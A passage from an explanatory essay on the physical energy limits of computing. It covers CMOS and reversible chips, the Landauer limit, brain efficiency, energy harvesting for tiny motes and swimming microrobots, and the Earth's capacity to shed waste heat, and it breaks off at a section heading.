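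Leakage wastes energy continuously, even though it looks negligible in the table. Ho and colleagues calculated that 80 billion older transistors, each leaking 10 billionths of an amp, would waste 520 watts while idle. Newer transistors, which wrap the controlling electrode around a raised fin of silicon, could cut this total to about a hundredth of a watt. Leakage also makes it harder to save energy by lowering the voltage, because a transistor barely turns off at a very low voltage. In theory, transistors can still switch at 0.036 volts, but some circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, and practical chips may need 0.5 volts.

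### How far ordinary chips can improve

Ho and colleagues then estimated the best efficiency that CMOS could ever reach. They chose arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which is precise enough for some artificial intelligence work, and added up two costs:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × wire length × capacitance per metre × voltage²)

A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch each time, each operation takes 30 switchings, and the estimate allows up to 3,000 to cover control circuits. It uses ranges of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules for the energy per switching, 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the voltage, and 12.5 to 190 nanometres for the length of wire charged at each switching. It takes the Landauer limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT rather than kT ln 2, but the ranges are wide enough for this not to matter. At the middle of these ranges,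 wires and transistors use about the same amount of energy.

Random draws from all the ranges gave a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a spread of about a factor of five either way. Even at this ceiling, each operation would release about 74,000 times the Landauer limit in heat.

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when the estimate was made, performs 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule. Assuming that the energy an operation uses rises with the square of its precision, the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. Efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach the limit in the mid-2040s.

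The squared relation overstates how close present chips are to the ceiling. Nvidia rates its later B200 at about 9 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second for 1,000 watts, or 9 × 10¹² per joule. That is about 1/500 of the four-bit ceiling and only four times the chip's 16-bit figure, whereas the squared relation predicts sixteen times.

The energy efficiency of transistors themselves is improving more slowly than the old trend. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's newest manufacturing process, announced in June 2026, is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021. At the old rate of doubling every 2.7 years, efficiency would have risen about 260 percent over the same period. A 207-fold gain would take ten more steps of the size IBM reported, unless designers find savings elsewhere.

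The ceiling could be too high or too low. It counts only wires within the arithmetic unit and ignores the energy used to move data to and from memory, which raises the estimate. It also leaves out optical links, carbon nanotube wires and chips that compute inside their memory, any of which might exceed it. Most importantly, it assumes that chips will continue to dissipate the energy they put into each transistor and wire.

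### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum energy loss applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could avoid it. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that such a machine can carry out any computation, and he and Landauer explained how in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Scientific American, 1985).

The solution is to use gates whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. One such gate, the Fredkin gate, has three inputs and three outputs. The first input, the control bit, always passes through unchanged. The other two bits swap places if the control bit is 1 and otherwise pass through unchanged. The gate works as an AND gate when bit A is the control, bit B is the second input and the third input is 0. The third output is then 1 only if A and B are both 1. The other two outputs hold leftover bits, and A and B can be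 recovered from all three outputs together.

A long reversible computation accumulates intermediate data, and erasing it would release all the heat that the reversible gates had avoided. Bennett's solution was to copy the answer into blank memory and then run the whole computation backwards, which removes the intermediate data and returns the machine to its starting state. This takes about twice as many steps, along with enough memory to hold the intermediate data until it is removed. The blank memory must also have been cleared beforehand, and using it again means erasing the old answer. However, this can release far less heat than erasing the intermediate data, because an answer may be only a few bits long after a computation of many billions of steps.

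A computer that erases no information still loses energy to friction. Bennett and Landauer imagined balls moving through pipes filled with a thick fluid. Drag is proportional to speed, so pushing the balls the same distance at half the speed takes half the energy. The energy can be made as small as the user likes if they are willing to wait longer for the result.

Living cells already do something similar. Random jostling moves RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes, both forwards and backwards. A chemical imbalance makes forward steps slightly more common. When chemists reduce the imbalance, the enzyme copies more slowly and releases less heat for each letter.

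Correcting errors does keep the minimum energy for reliable computing above zero. Bennett and Landauer also described a computer made of colliding billiard balls that could run without friction, but the random motion of molecules in the balls would ruin the calculation after a few dozen collisions. A mechanism that nudges a stray ball back onto its path destroys the information about how it strayed, and so releases heat. If one operation in a million failed and each repair erased 100 bits, repairs would add a ten-thousandth of the Landauer limit per operation. A reliable machine can therefore use far less energy per operation than the limit.

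### Reversible chips so far

Electronic versions replace the sudden switching of ordinary chips with gradual changes in voltage, a method called adiabatic switching. Suppose a circuit has resistance R and capacitance C. Connecting it suddenly to a fixed voltage V turns ½CV² into heat, however small the resistance. If the supply instead raises its voltage steadily over a time τ, much longer than RC, the current stays at CV/τ and the heat is

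current² × R × τ = (RC/τ) × CV²

When the charging time τ is ten times RC, the circuit's resistance multiplied by its capacitance, charging produces a fifth of the usual heat. Doubling the charging time halves that heat. The supply then draws the stored charge back out just as slowly.

Slowing each step stops saving energy at very low speeds, because charge has more time to leak away. Suppose a gate ordinarily uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules, has an RC time constant of 10⁻¹¹ seconds, and has one transistor leaking at the low rate that Ho and colleagues give for newer designs. Its total heat is smallest, at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, when each step takes about 0.12 microseconds. That is about 3,000 times less than usual and 11 times the Landauer limit. The real heat would be higher, because this calculation ignores losses in the power supply.

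Energy losses in the power supply are now the main obstacle to reversible computing. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS chips. It explains that as much energy flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, so the chip saves energy only if the supply recovers and reuses most of it. A supply that loses a tenth of the energy in each cycle limits the saving to a factor of ten, however efficient the logic is.

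Vaire Computing, a company in London, has tried to solve this by building the supply into the chip as a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. By May 2025 the company had built a test chip whose resonator could recycle half of its energy on average, according to BeBeez's *Vaire Computing tapes out demo chip* (2025).

In a fuller test that August, Vaire's Ice River chip used about 30 percent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist who worked on reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, said it was the first to combine reversible logic with a resonating power supply on the chip. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a recovery factor of 1.41 for an adding circuit, which is consistent with the 30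 percent saving, and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, both at 500 million cycles per second.

Ice River shows that the method can save energy even after counting the supply's losses, but its circuits were very simple and built with an older, 22-nanometre process. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*) that the company had kept the logic basic and unoptimized to concentrate on the resonator, and that its second chip would aim for competitive performance. Nobody has yet shown a reversible processor that runs ordinary software using less energy than a good conventional one.

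Other researchers are working on the logic. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulated one adiabatic design in a more modern process. At 3 billion cycles per second, the design's simplest gates used at most 2 percent more energy with a realistic power supply than with an ideal one. The simulations also found losses that don't shrink when the circuit slows down, including a previously unreported one in which an output charges needlessly. *RENESIS* (2026) describes software that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones and checks whether the energy they recover is worth the extra wires, leftover bits and backward steps.

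### Will reversible computing ever be practical?

Supporters of reversible computing say it offers more room for improvement than any other approach. FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates of up to 4,000 times the efficiency of ordinary chips, and says Vaire plans to have a competitive product by 2027 or 2028. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* argues that conventional savings will soon run short and that supercomputers will then need reversible logic to keep improving. Vaire's *Whitepapers* page states a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years".

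That belief is hard to justify from a 30 percent saving. To reach a factor of 4,000, the supply would have to return 99.975 percent of the energy in every cycle. Cutting the heat per step a hundredfold also means running about a hundred times slower, so doing the same work in the same time takes a hundred times as many circuits. Ho and colleagues estimated that running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity, against $30,000 for the chip. Replacing one such chip with a hundred slower ones would therefore cost about $3 million and save at most $3,000 in electricity. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University who called the Ice River result exciting, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream.

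Reversible computing is a poor investment for most buyers today, but it could matter a great deal if hardware became cheap and energy or cooling became scarce, as in the grandest proposals for spreading computation. If heat per step is proportional to speed, a reversible computer with N circuits and a fixed power supply P can perform operations at a rate proportional to √(N × P). With a hundred times as many circuits, it could do ten times as much computing on the same power. Ordinary chips gain nothing from extra circuits once all the available power is in use.

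### Why a refrigerator does not beat the limit

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so it might seem that a very cold computer could erase bits almost for free. The erasing does get cheaper, but a computer colder than its surroundings needs a refrigerator to push its heat out. The second law says that moving heat Q from temperature T₁ up to T₂ takes work of at least Q(T₂/T₁ − 1). The total energy for erasing one bit in the cold is therefore at least

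kT₁ ln 2 + kT₁ ln 2 × (T₂/T₁ − 1) = kT₂ ln 2

which is the same as erasing it at the temperature of the surroundings. Real refrigerators fall short of this ideal, so the bill is higher.

Cooling can still help real devices, because they use far more energy than the limit requires. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a memory that stores a bit in a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance. At −269 °C, flipping the bit takes an estimated five times the Landauer limit for that temperature, or about 2 × 10⁻²² joules, which is claimed to be a million times less than today's chips use. Counting the energy needed to run an ideal refrigerator would multiply the total by 72 and cut the advantage to about 14,000, and a real refrigerator would cut it several times further. That would still be a big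 improvement, if the rest of a computer could match the single bit. Once refrigeration is counted, the temperature of the surroundings sets the limit, so only colder surroundings can lower it. For this reason, some futurists suggest waiting for the universe to cool.

### How efficient is the brain?

People often cite the human brain, which uses 20 watts, as proof that computing could use far less energy. By common rough estimates, its connections pass 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals per second, or 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹³ per joule. Each signal therefore uses 7 million to 70 million times the Landauer limit. Some of this energy goes to sending signals along nerve fibres, which are a kind of wiring, and some goes to pumping charged atoms across cell membranes so that the cells stay ready to fire.

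If one signal in the brain is equivalent to about one 4-bit operation, the best chips are already in the same range of energy efficiency as the brain, and the CMOS limit is roughly a hundred to a thousand times higher. But nobody knows how many operations one signal is equivalent to. A single connection may do more computation than one multiplication, which would make the brain more efficient than this comparison suggests.

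The brain has a clearer lead in what it achieves with its energy. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, estimate that training Pythia 1B, a small language model, on about 300 billion word fragments took 7.3 × 10⁹ joules. That much energy would run a brain for nearly 12 years. By age twelve, a child has heard perhaps a thousandth as many words and can talk, read and find the way home. Pythia 1B is very weak by present standards. The brain's advantage over AI seems to lie mostly in how much it learns from each signal, so transistors that use less energy won't eliminate it alone.

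### What learning has to cost

Takahashi and Hayashi also studied how much heat learning requires. A learner with limited memory has to overwrite old information to keep anything new, and by Landauer's principle, this releases heat. They show that over repeated rounds, the number of bits it learns about its environment cannot exceed the heat it releases divided by kT ln 2. At room temperature, this limit is 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

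The bound fails if the learner is given blank memory, because a reversible gate can copy information about the world into blank bits while releasing arbitrarily little heat. Clearing that memory beforehand already used energy. Claims about energy-efficient learning therefore depend on whether they count that energy.

As an example, Takahashi and Hayashi compared Pythia 1B with a version less than half its size. The larger model predicts text better by about 0.46 bits per word fragment, or 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion fragments. Training it took an extra 4.4 × 10⁹ joules, so the gain was roughly 0.1 bits per joule. This is more than 10²¹ times below the bound, but the comparison is loose because the billion fragments were an arbitrary choice. Testing the same two models on a trillion fragments would have given 100 bits per joule. They acknowledge that the figure depends on such conventions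 and propose it as a way to compare systems tested under the same rules.

Hasegawa (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Classifiers*, considered a simpler task, that of deciding which of two kinds of thing one is looking at. The machine in this model hops at random between a set of states, at rates that depend on the object, and its final state gives the answer. If it produces no entropy it is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Higher accuracy requires more entropy or more hops. One version of the result is

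error ≥ ½ × (1 − √(1 − e^(−A)))

where A is the machine's initial rate of hopping, added up for the two kinds of object and multiplied by the time allowed. An error rate of 1 percent needs an A of at least 3.2, and one in a million needs only 12.4.

The matching bound on entropy is equally weak. If entropy builds up steadily, the bound no longer rules out perfect accuracy once the total for the two cases reaches about 4.9k. At room temperature this corresponds to roughly 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat, and a single 16-bit arithmetic step on an ordinary chip releases several million times more. Hasegawa's proof also assumes that the hopping rates stay constant during the decision. That assumption is reasonable for a receptor on a living cell, but a reversible computer works by changing its voltages slowly during each step, so the proof does not show that such a computer would have to release even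 this much heat.

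## How much power a very small computer can collect

A mote runs on energy it collects from its surroundings, energy beamed to it, or the initial charge in its battery. Its location can matter more than its design. A device the size of a dust grain could collect over a trillion times as much power on a sunny roof as deep inside solid rock.

### What the surroundings offer

Direct sunlight provides far more power than the other common sources, at about 1,000 watts per square metre. *Self-powered intelligence for personalized healthcare* puts the typical efficiency of solar cells at 10 to 22 percent, so a square metre of cells would produce 100 to 220 watts of electricity. Indoor light delivers only about 1 watt per square metre, according to *Energy Harvesting Technologies for Achieving Self-Powered Wireless Sensor Networks*, and a solar cell turns roughly a tenth of that into electricity.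 A mote that moves from full sun to an indoor room loses about 99.9 percent of its supply.

Jia (2026) reports in *MEMS Energy Harvesting* that radio-wave harvesters of about one square or cubic centimetre typically produce between a tenth of a microwatt and a few microwatts, or roughly 0.001 to 0.01 watts per square metre. A mote in an ordinary street may collect less. *On the comparison of energy sources* (2015) estimated that moonlight can supply more energy than a city's background radio waves, and a full moon provides only about 0.001 watts per square metre, so Jia's higher figures probably require a nearby transmitter.

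A vibration harvester contains a weight on a spring. When the object it sits on shakes, the weight lags behind, and the relative motion drives a small generator. Jia's range for the piezoelectric type, which squeezes or bends a crystal, works out at 1 to 1,000 watts per cubic metre. Individual devices vary even more. In one comparison in *Energy Harvesting Technologies for Achieving Self-Powered Wireless Sensor Networks*, a harvester the size of a small teacup produced about 2,200 watts per cubic metre. The smallest harvester compared, at 35 cubic millimetres, produced about 0.16 watts per cubic metre, or 5 nanowatts (billionths of a watt) in total, even though it was shaken with an acceleration equal to that of gravity.

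A computer can draw power from heat only if something cooler is nearby. An ideal engine can turn at most a fraction (T₁ − T₂)/T₁ of the heat it receives into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the hotter and cooler temperatures in kelvins. At room temperature, a difference of five degrees allows at most 1.7 percent of the heat to become work. According to Jia, thermoelectric generators, which make electricity directly from a temperature difference, produce roughly 0.01 to 1 watt per square metre.

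The power available from chemical fuel depends just as much on location. Inside a body, a mote could run on glucose and similar fuels, which would supply 0.01 to 0.1 watts per square metre by Jia's figures. Mud under the open ocean supplies far less. LaRowe and Amend (2015), in *Power limits for microbial life*, calculated that the breakdown of organic particles at one site in the South Pacific supplies 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ watts per cubic metre.

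The ground gives off heat everywhere. *Geo-neutrinos and Earth's interior* (2007) puts the average flow at 0.065 watts per square metre on the continents and 0.101 under the oceans. The total is about 46 terawatts, of which radioactive elements produce about 20, according to *Deep-Ocean Application-Specific Neutrino Experiment* (2026), although other models of the Earth's composition put the radioactive part between 10 and 33. The total heat flow is more than twice the power humanity uses, but it's spread over the whole planet. In the crust around Sudbury in Canada, *Perceiving the crust in 3D* (2017) found that radioactivity releases about a millionth of a watt in each cubic metre of rock.

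The last column of the table applies these densities to a device 0.21 by 0.34 by 0.05 millimetres, the size of the swimming robots that Lassiter, Lee and colleagues built with onboard computers (*Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute*, 2025).

| Source | Power density | Robot-sized device (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Full sunlight | 100–220 W/m², as electricity | 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
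| Temperature differences | 0.01–1 W/m², as electricity | up to 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Indoor light | 0.1 W/m², as electricity | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Glucose and similar fuels | 0.01–0.1 W/m², as electricity | up to 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Vibration | 1–1,000 W/m³, as electricity | up to 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Radio waves | 0.001–0.01 W/m², as electricity | up to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Heat from the ground, on land | 0.065 W/m², as heat | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
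| Seabed mud | 10⁻¹⁰–10⁻⁶ W/m³, as chemical energy | up to 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Radioactivity in rock | 10⁻⁶ W/m³, as heat | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The entry for ground heat is so low because the device is thin. Temperature in continental rock rises by about 26 °C per kilometre of depth, so the top and bottom of something 0.05 millimetres thick differ by about a millionth of a degree. An ideal engine could turn only four billionths of the heat passing through it into work. The last two rows assume that the device captures all the energy released in a volume of mud or rock equal to its own, which no real device could do.

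*Electrostatic Conversion for Vibration Energy Harvesting* (2012) concludes that no ambient source works everywhere, and Jia agrees that there is no "super harvester". This is a problem for any plan to fill the environment with one kind of mote, since a design that works well in a field would stop working in a cupboard.

### What changes as a device shrinks

If an engineer halves every dimension of a mote, its surface falls to a quarter and its volume to an eighth. Light arrives through the surface, while a battery fills volume. A mote that spends energy as fast as its surface collects it can therefore run in the dark for a time proportional to its length:

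running time = stored energy ÷ power ∝ L³ ÷ L² = L

The one-millimetre battery that stores one joule could run a mote for about a day, but a battery a tenth as long would last less than three hours, even supplying only a hundredth of the power. Better battery materials would only multiply the running time by the same factor at every size. In *An Autonomous 16 mm3 Solar-Powered Node for Distributed Wireless Sensor Networks*, Warneke, Scott and colleagues cite a micromachined battery that holds 5.6 joules per cubic millimetre. Capacitors, which store charge without chemistry, hold about a hundredth of a joule in the same volume.

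Shrinking a device reduces the power it can collect from motion and heat more than the power it can collect from light. The force on a vibration harvester's weight is proportional to its mass, and so to L³, and the distance the weight can travel inside its case is proportional to L. For the same shaking, the power therefore falls as L⁴, and a harvester a hundredth as long produces a hundred-millionth as much. The table's entry for vibration is too high because it assumes that a speck-sized harvester produces as much power for its volume as one a centimetre across. The entry for temperature differences is also too high, because a thinner device has a smaller temperature difference across it. Where the temperature changes by 1 °C per centimetre, a device 0.05 millimetres thick has only 0.005 °C across it. "Tiny Computers Could Transform Our Lives", written for *Scientific American* by an employee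 of the chip designer Arm, gives this as the reason researchers had not yet made thermoelectric power work in the smallest computers.

Radio works poorly for very small computers because their antennas are much shorter than the wavelength. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2019) chose light for both power and communication in *A 0.04mm3 16nW Wireless and Batteryless Sensor System with Integrated Cortex-M0+ Processor*, partly because light-sensitive diodes can shrink to tens of micrometres without losing efficiency.

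Sunlight is the only source from which smaller machines can collect more power per gram. A cubic centimetre of silicon could make about 280,000 devices the size of the swimming robots, and laid flat they would cover 200 square centimetres, compared with one for the original cube. But dividing the silicon does not increase the sunlight that falls on a field, so once devices cover the ground, adding more only puts some of them in shade.

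Shrinking a device doesn't reduce its leakage unless designers also remove transistors or change them. Warneke, Last and colleagues explained in *Smart Dust* (2001) that smaller transistors use less energy each time they switch but leak more, because they have to turn on at a lower voltage. That trade-off can be acceptable in a busy processor, but a mote is idle most of the time, so it saves little switching energy while still leaking.

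Builders of the tiniest computers therefore use old manufacturing methods. Lassiter and colleagues chose a 55-nanometre process, far coarser than those used for leading chips, and kept the whole processor's leakage below 15 nanowatts. The low-leakage memory cells are so large that each robot has room for only about 500 bits. The team estimates that a newer process could increase this nearly a hundredfold, provided that the transistors still turn on at a high enough voltage to limit leakage.

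### Sleeping and working in bursts

Most sensors have very little to do. For a device that measures pressure inside the eye, a reading every 10 or 15 minutes counts as continuous, according to SPIE's *Millimeter-scale nearly perpetual sensor system*, an account by one of the designers at the University of Michigan. Between readings the mote can sleep, and its average power is then

average power = sleeping power + (energy per task ÷ time between tasks)

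One Michigan mote from 2013 used 20 microwatts when active and 11 nanowatts on standby. If it woke for a tenth of a second every ten minutes, its active periods would add only about 3 nanowatts to its average power, and standby would account for nearly four fifths of the energy it used. Making the processor more efficient would hardly help, so designers have to reduce the standby power.

The main method is power gating, in which a very low-leakage transistor disconnects idle circuits from the supply. Memory, the timer that wakes the device and the circuits that manage its power must stay on. In the eye-sensor design, the timer used 63 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) and each bit of memory used 3.3 femtowatts (thousandths of a picowatt). The designers intended the device to survive a year without light, which required an average below 5 nanowatts because its battery held only about 0.16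 joules. Scientific American reported that by 2018 the Michigan group had reduced the resting power of one computer to 30 picowatts. At that rate, the same battery would hold enough energy for more than 160 years, although its chemicals would fail long before then.

Devices without batteries have to work in shorter bursts. They collect charge in a capacitor, compute until it runs low, and wait for it to refill. This is called intermittent computing, and it works only if the device can save its progress before the power goes. The tiny computers that IBM and Michigan announced in 2018 lost their programs and data as soon as the light went out, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M researchers create world’s smallest computer* (2018), and David Blaauw, who helped to lead the Michigan work, was unsure whether they should count as computers. Flash memory keeps its contents without power,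 but writing to it takes a large burst of energy. IEEE Spectrum's *Speck-Size Computers* describes larger motes with a megabyte of redesigned flash.

Storage also limits how much computing a device can do in one burst. In 2017 the Michigan group built a processor for motes that runs neural networks, the programs used for face and voice recognition, on 288 microwatts. A device collecting 75 nanowatts could save enough energy to run this processor for one second every 64 minutes. A capacitor that holds that much energy would have about eight times the volume of a whole swimming robot, so the robot would have to do the work in much smaller pieces.

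Liu, Truesdell and colleagues built chips that sit along a fibre, share the power they collect and adjust their performance together (*A 33nW Fully Autonomous SoC with Distributed Cooperative Energy Harvesting*). Sharing power could keep a shaded chip running, but like sleeping, it does not increase the total supply.

### From smart dust to swimming robots

The Berkeley engineers who proposed smart dust had a working mote of 63 cubic millimetres by 2001. It received signals from a laser and replied by tilting a tiny mirror to reflect the light or not. A hearing-aid battery took up much of the space. *Preliminary Smart Dust Mote*, a set of slides by Warneke, Atwood and Pister, breaks down the simulated power budget of 17 microwatts. Raising the voltage for the mirror took 12.5 microwatts and the light receiver took 4, while the digital circuits used 0.0006. Those circuits only produced a string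 of random-looking bits in place of sensor data, so their figure is a poor guide to the power that real computing needs. The budget does show how much power a mote can need for communication alone.

According to the same slides, 0.7 square millimetres of the group's early solar cells could power the mote in sunlight, but it would have needed about 80 square millimetres in fluorescent room light.

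A later Berkeley mote fitted into 16 cubic millimetres and ran entirely on 2.6 square millimetres of solar cells. It measured light levels and transmitted them, but needed roughly full sunlight to work. Its fixed circuit stepped through 13 states in order and could not be programmed.

The Michigan Micro Mote project put general-purpose processors into packages of about a cubic millimetre. Wu and colleagues described a much smaller device, at 0.04 cubic millimetres, which used 16 nanowatts and could measure the temperature of a cluster of cells to within about a tenth of a degree. It could be that small because it had no battery and relied on a base station that never switched off. The mote's own clock ticked only 46 times per second, and the base station supplied an accurate clock signal as well as light several times brighter than that in an ordinary office.

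In December 2025, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan announced the swimming robots. Each has a processor, temperature sensors and four electrodes that push on charged atoms in the surrounding liquid, which drags the robot along at a few micrometres per second. In one test, Lassiter and colleagues programmed a robot to turn on the spot while the water stayed warm and to swim in an arc when it cooled. When they reversed the temperature gradient, the robot swam again until it reached warmer water. The chips cost less than a dollar per robot, and the researchers think mass production could bring this down to a cent.

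| Device | Volume (mm³) | Power | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 2001 | 63 | 17 µW | fixed circuit |
| Berkeley, 2002 | 16 | about 21 µW for digital circuits | fixed circuit |
| Michigan, 2018 | 0.04 | 16 nW | about 4,000 bits |
| Pennsylvania and Michigan, 2025 | 0.0036 | about 100 nW | about 500 bits |

Accounts of the robots' power differ. The University of Michigan's *World’s smallest programmable robots perform tasks* gives 75 nanowatts as the power for running the program, while the University of Pennsylvania's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) gives that figure as the solar cells' total output. Lassiter and colleagues put the whole budget at about 100 nanowatts, with swimming taking about 60. The computer therefore probably uses less than 75 nanowatts, so 75 is a generous figure for calculations.

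Solar cells cover most of each robot but supply only 75 nanowatts. The robots need at least 200 watts of light per square metre, a fifth of full sun. At that brightness, about 14 microwatts of light falls on each robot, and less than 1 percent becomes usable power. If cells as efficient as ordinary solar panels covered the whole top, the robot could collect about 14 microwatts of electricity in full sun, nearly 200 times its present supply.

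### Matching a brain, and reading a small language model

Matching a brain's 20 watts would take about 270 million robot-sized computers, each collecting 75 nanowatts. Together they would have a volume of roughly a litre, close to a brain's, but they would need to lie flat over about 19 square metres to catch the light. At a cent each, they would cost $2.7 million. An ordinary solar panel of a tenth of a square metre could supply the same 20 watts in full sun, so scattering computers is a very inefficient way to collect power. Matching a brain's power also would not mean matching its thinking, since each computer has only 500 bits of memory.

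The second example is a small language model with a billion parameters, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. A typical small model uses every parameter once for each word fragment it produces. If each parameter takes four bits, the computer has to read 4 billion bits per fragment. At 5 picojoules per bit, the earlier figure for fetching data from main memory, reading them takes 0.02 joules. A robot-sized computer running on 75 nanowatts would need about three days to collect that energy, and about two months to collect enough for a sentence of twenty fragments.

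The parameters also wouldn't fit in the robot's present memory, since they need 8 million times as much. Even if the whole robot stored data as densely as a modern memory card, it would hold only about an eighth of them. Keeping them in the kind of low-leakage memory used in the Michigan eye sensor would take 13 microwatts, more than 170 times the robot's power supply, before the computer read anything.

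Physics allows a much shorter wait. If handling each bit released only 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the minimum given earlier for a reliable ordinary switch, the computer could read the whole model in 14 milliseconds on the same 75 nanowatts. At the Landauer limit, it would take 0.15 milliseconds, so the computer could read the model more than 6,000 times per second. Arithmetic would slow it down, since a billion four-bit multiplications would take about three seconds at the maximum efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips. The three-day wait is therefore an engineering limit, and the supply of sunlight doesn't rule out a speck that runs a small language model.

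### Places that cannot power much computing

A mote in darkness has far less power available, however good its circuits are. It might use vibration near machinery or glucose inside an animal, but a closed cupboard or a cave may offer almost nothing. Stored energy can cover short gaps. A battery as large as an entire swimming robot, holding 1 joule per cubic millimetre, could supply 75 nanowatts for 13 hours, about one night.

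Hardly any sunlight reaches the ocean below about 1,000 metres. Bradley, Arndt and colleagues (2020), in *Widespread energy limitation to life in global subseafloor sediments*, calculated that all the microbes in the seabed sediments they studied use 37.3 gigawatts, less than the world's data centres use. Spread over the whole ocean floor, this is about a ten-thousandth of a watt per square metre. The microbes survive by doing extremely little, and most use between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁶ watts each, according to *Sources and Fluxes of Organic Carbon and Energy to Microorganisms*. The lower figure is enough to erase only three or four bits per second at the Landauer limit. Hot springs on the seabed offer more power, because an engine can run on the temperature difference between their very hot water and the near-freezing water around it, but they occupy a tiny part of the ocean floor.

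Deep rock is the hardest place for a very small computer to collect power. A robot-sized computer that somehow captured all the radioactive energy released in its own volume of rock would need about 180 million years to read the billion-parameter model once at 5 picojoules per bit. Even at the Landauer limit, it would need 37 days. Ground heat might provide several times as much power, but that would still be close to useless at this size. A geothermal plant can produce much more by drilling to connect hot rock far below with cool air or water at the surface, but it is a large power station, and the computer would need a cable to it.

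A cubic kilometre of such rock releases about 1,000 watts through radioactivity, roughly what one large processor uses. One 75-nanowatt computer in every cubic centimetre would need 75 megawatts in total, or 75,000 times as much. Nearly all of that power would have to come from elsewhere, through cables, in beams or as fuel. One possible fuel is manufactured radioactive material. Jia's figures for it range from 0.1 to 10 watts per cubic metre of harvester, at least 100,000 times what the same volume of rock releases. Someone would still have to make the material, deliver it to each computer and replace it as it decayed.

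## How much heat the Earth can shed

Cables, beams and fuel could bring a computer far more power than its surroundings supply. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The planet therefore warms when people release heat that would not otherwise have been there. This warming is tiny today but would become serious at roughly fifty times the power humanity now uses.

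### The planet's heat balance

Every warm object gives off radiation. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a perfect radiator emits σT⁴ watts from each square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A 1 percent rise in temperature therefore increases the radiation by about 4 percent. This steadies the Earth's temperature, because a planet that takes in more heat than it emits warms until it emits as much as it takes in.

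Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write the balance like this, in watts per square metre averaged over the whole surface:

(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth catches sunlight as a disc but has four times the area of that disc, so S is divided by four. A is the albedo, the share of sunlight the Earth reflects, which is about 0.3. The Earth therefore absorbs 238 watts per square metre. Q is the heat that people add, and T is the average surface temperature, 288 kelvins. τ accounts for the greenhouse effect. Gases in the air send some of the surface's radiation back down, so only about 61 percent of it escapes to space.

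Humanity's present energy use makes Q about 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air have the same effect as an extra 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. If a civilization grew by burning coal and gas, greenhouse warming would become a problem long before waste heat did, so the heat limit mainly concerns a civilization that has switched to cleaner fuels.

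### Which energy sources add heat

Fossil, fission and fusion power all add heat to the Earth, because they release energy that would otherwise stay stored in coal, uranium or the deuterium in seawater (a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use). A typical nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each watt that a computer draws from it adds about three watts of heat to the planet. Solar power beamed down from orbit would also add heat, because the sunlight it uses would otherwise have missed the Earth.

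Sunlight that reaches the ground is already part of the balance. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for this reason. For solar power this is only partly right, because panels are usually darker than the ground they cover and absorb light that would have gone back to space. Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as

extra heat = (A − Aₛ) ÷ (1 − Aₛ) × power collected

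where Aₛ is the albedo of the panels. Perfectly black panels that turned all their light into electricity would add 30 percent of that power as extra heat. If they covered the whole planet, it would warm by about 27 °C.

Real panels compare less well, since they turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity. If they reflect 10 percent of the light and stand on desert sand that reflects 35 percent, they absorb 90 of every 100 joules of sunlight, where the bare sand absorbed 65. The planet gains 25 joules of heat for every 20 joules of electricity, so each watt of computing adds 1.25 watts of heat, less than half the figure for nuclear power. On a dark roof, which absorbs about as much light as the panels do, they would add almost no heat.

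### What 10¹⁵ watts would do

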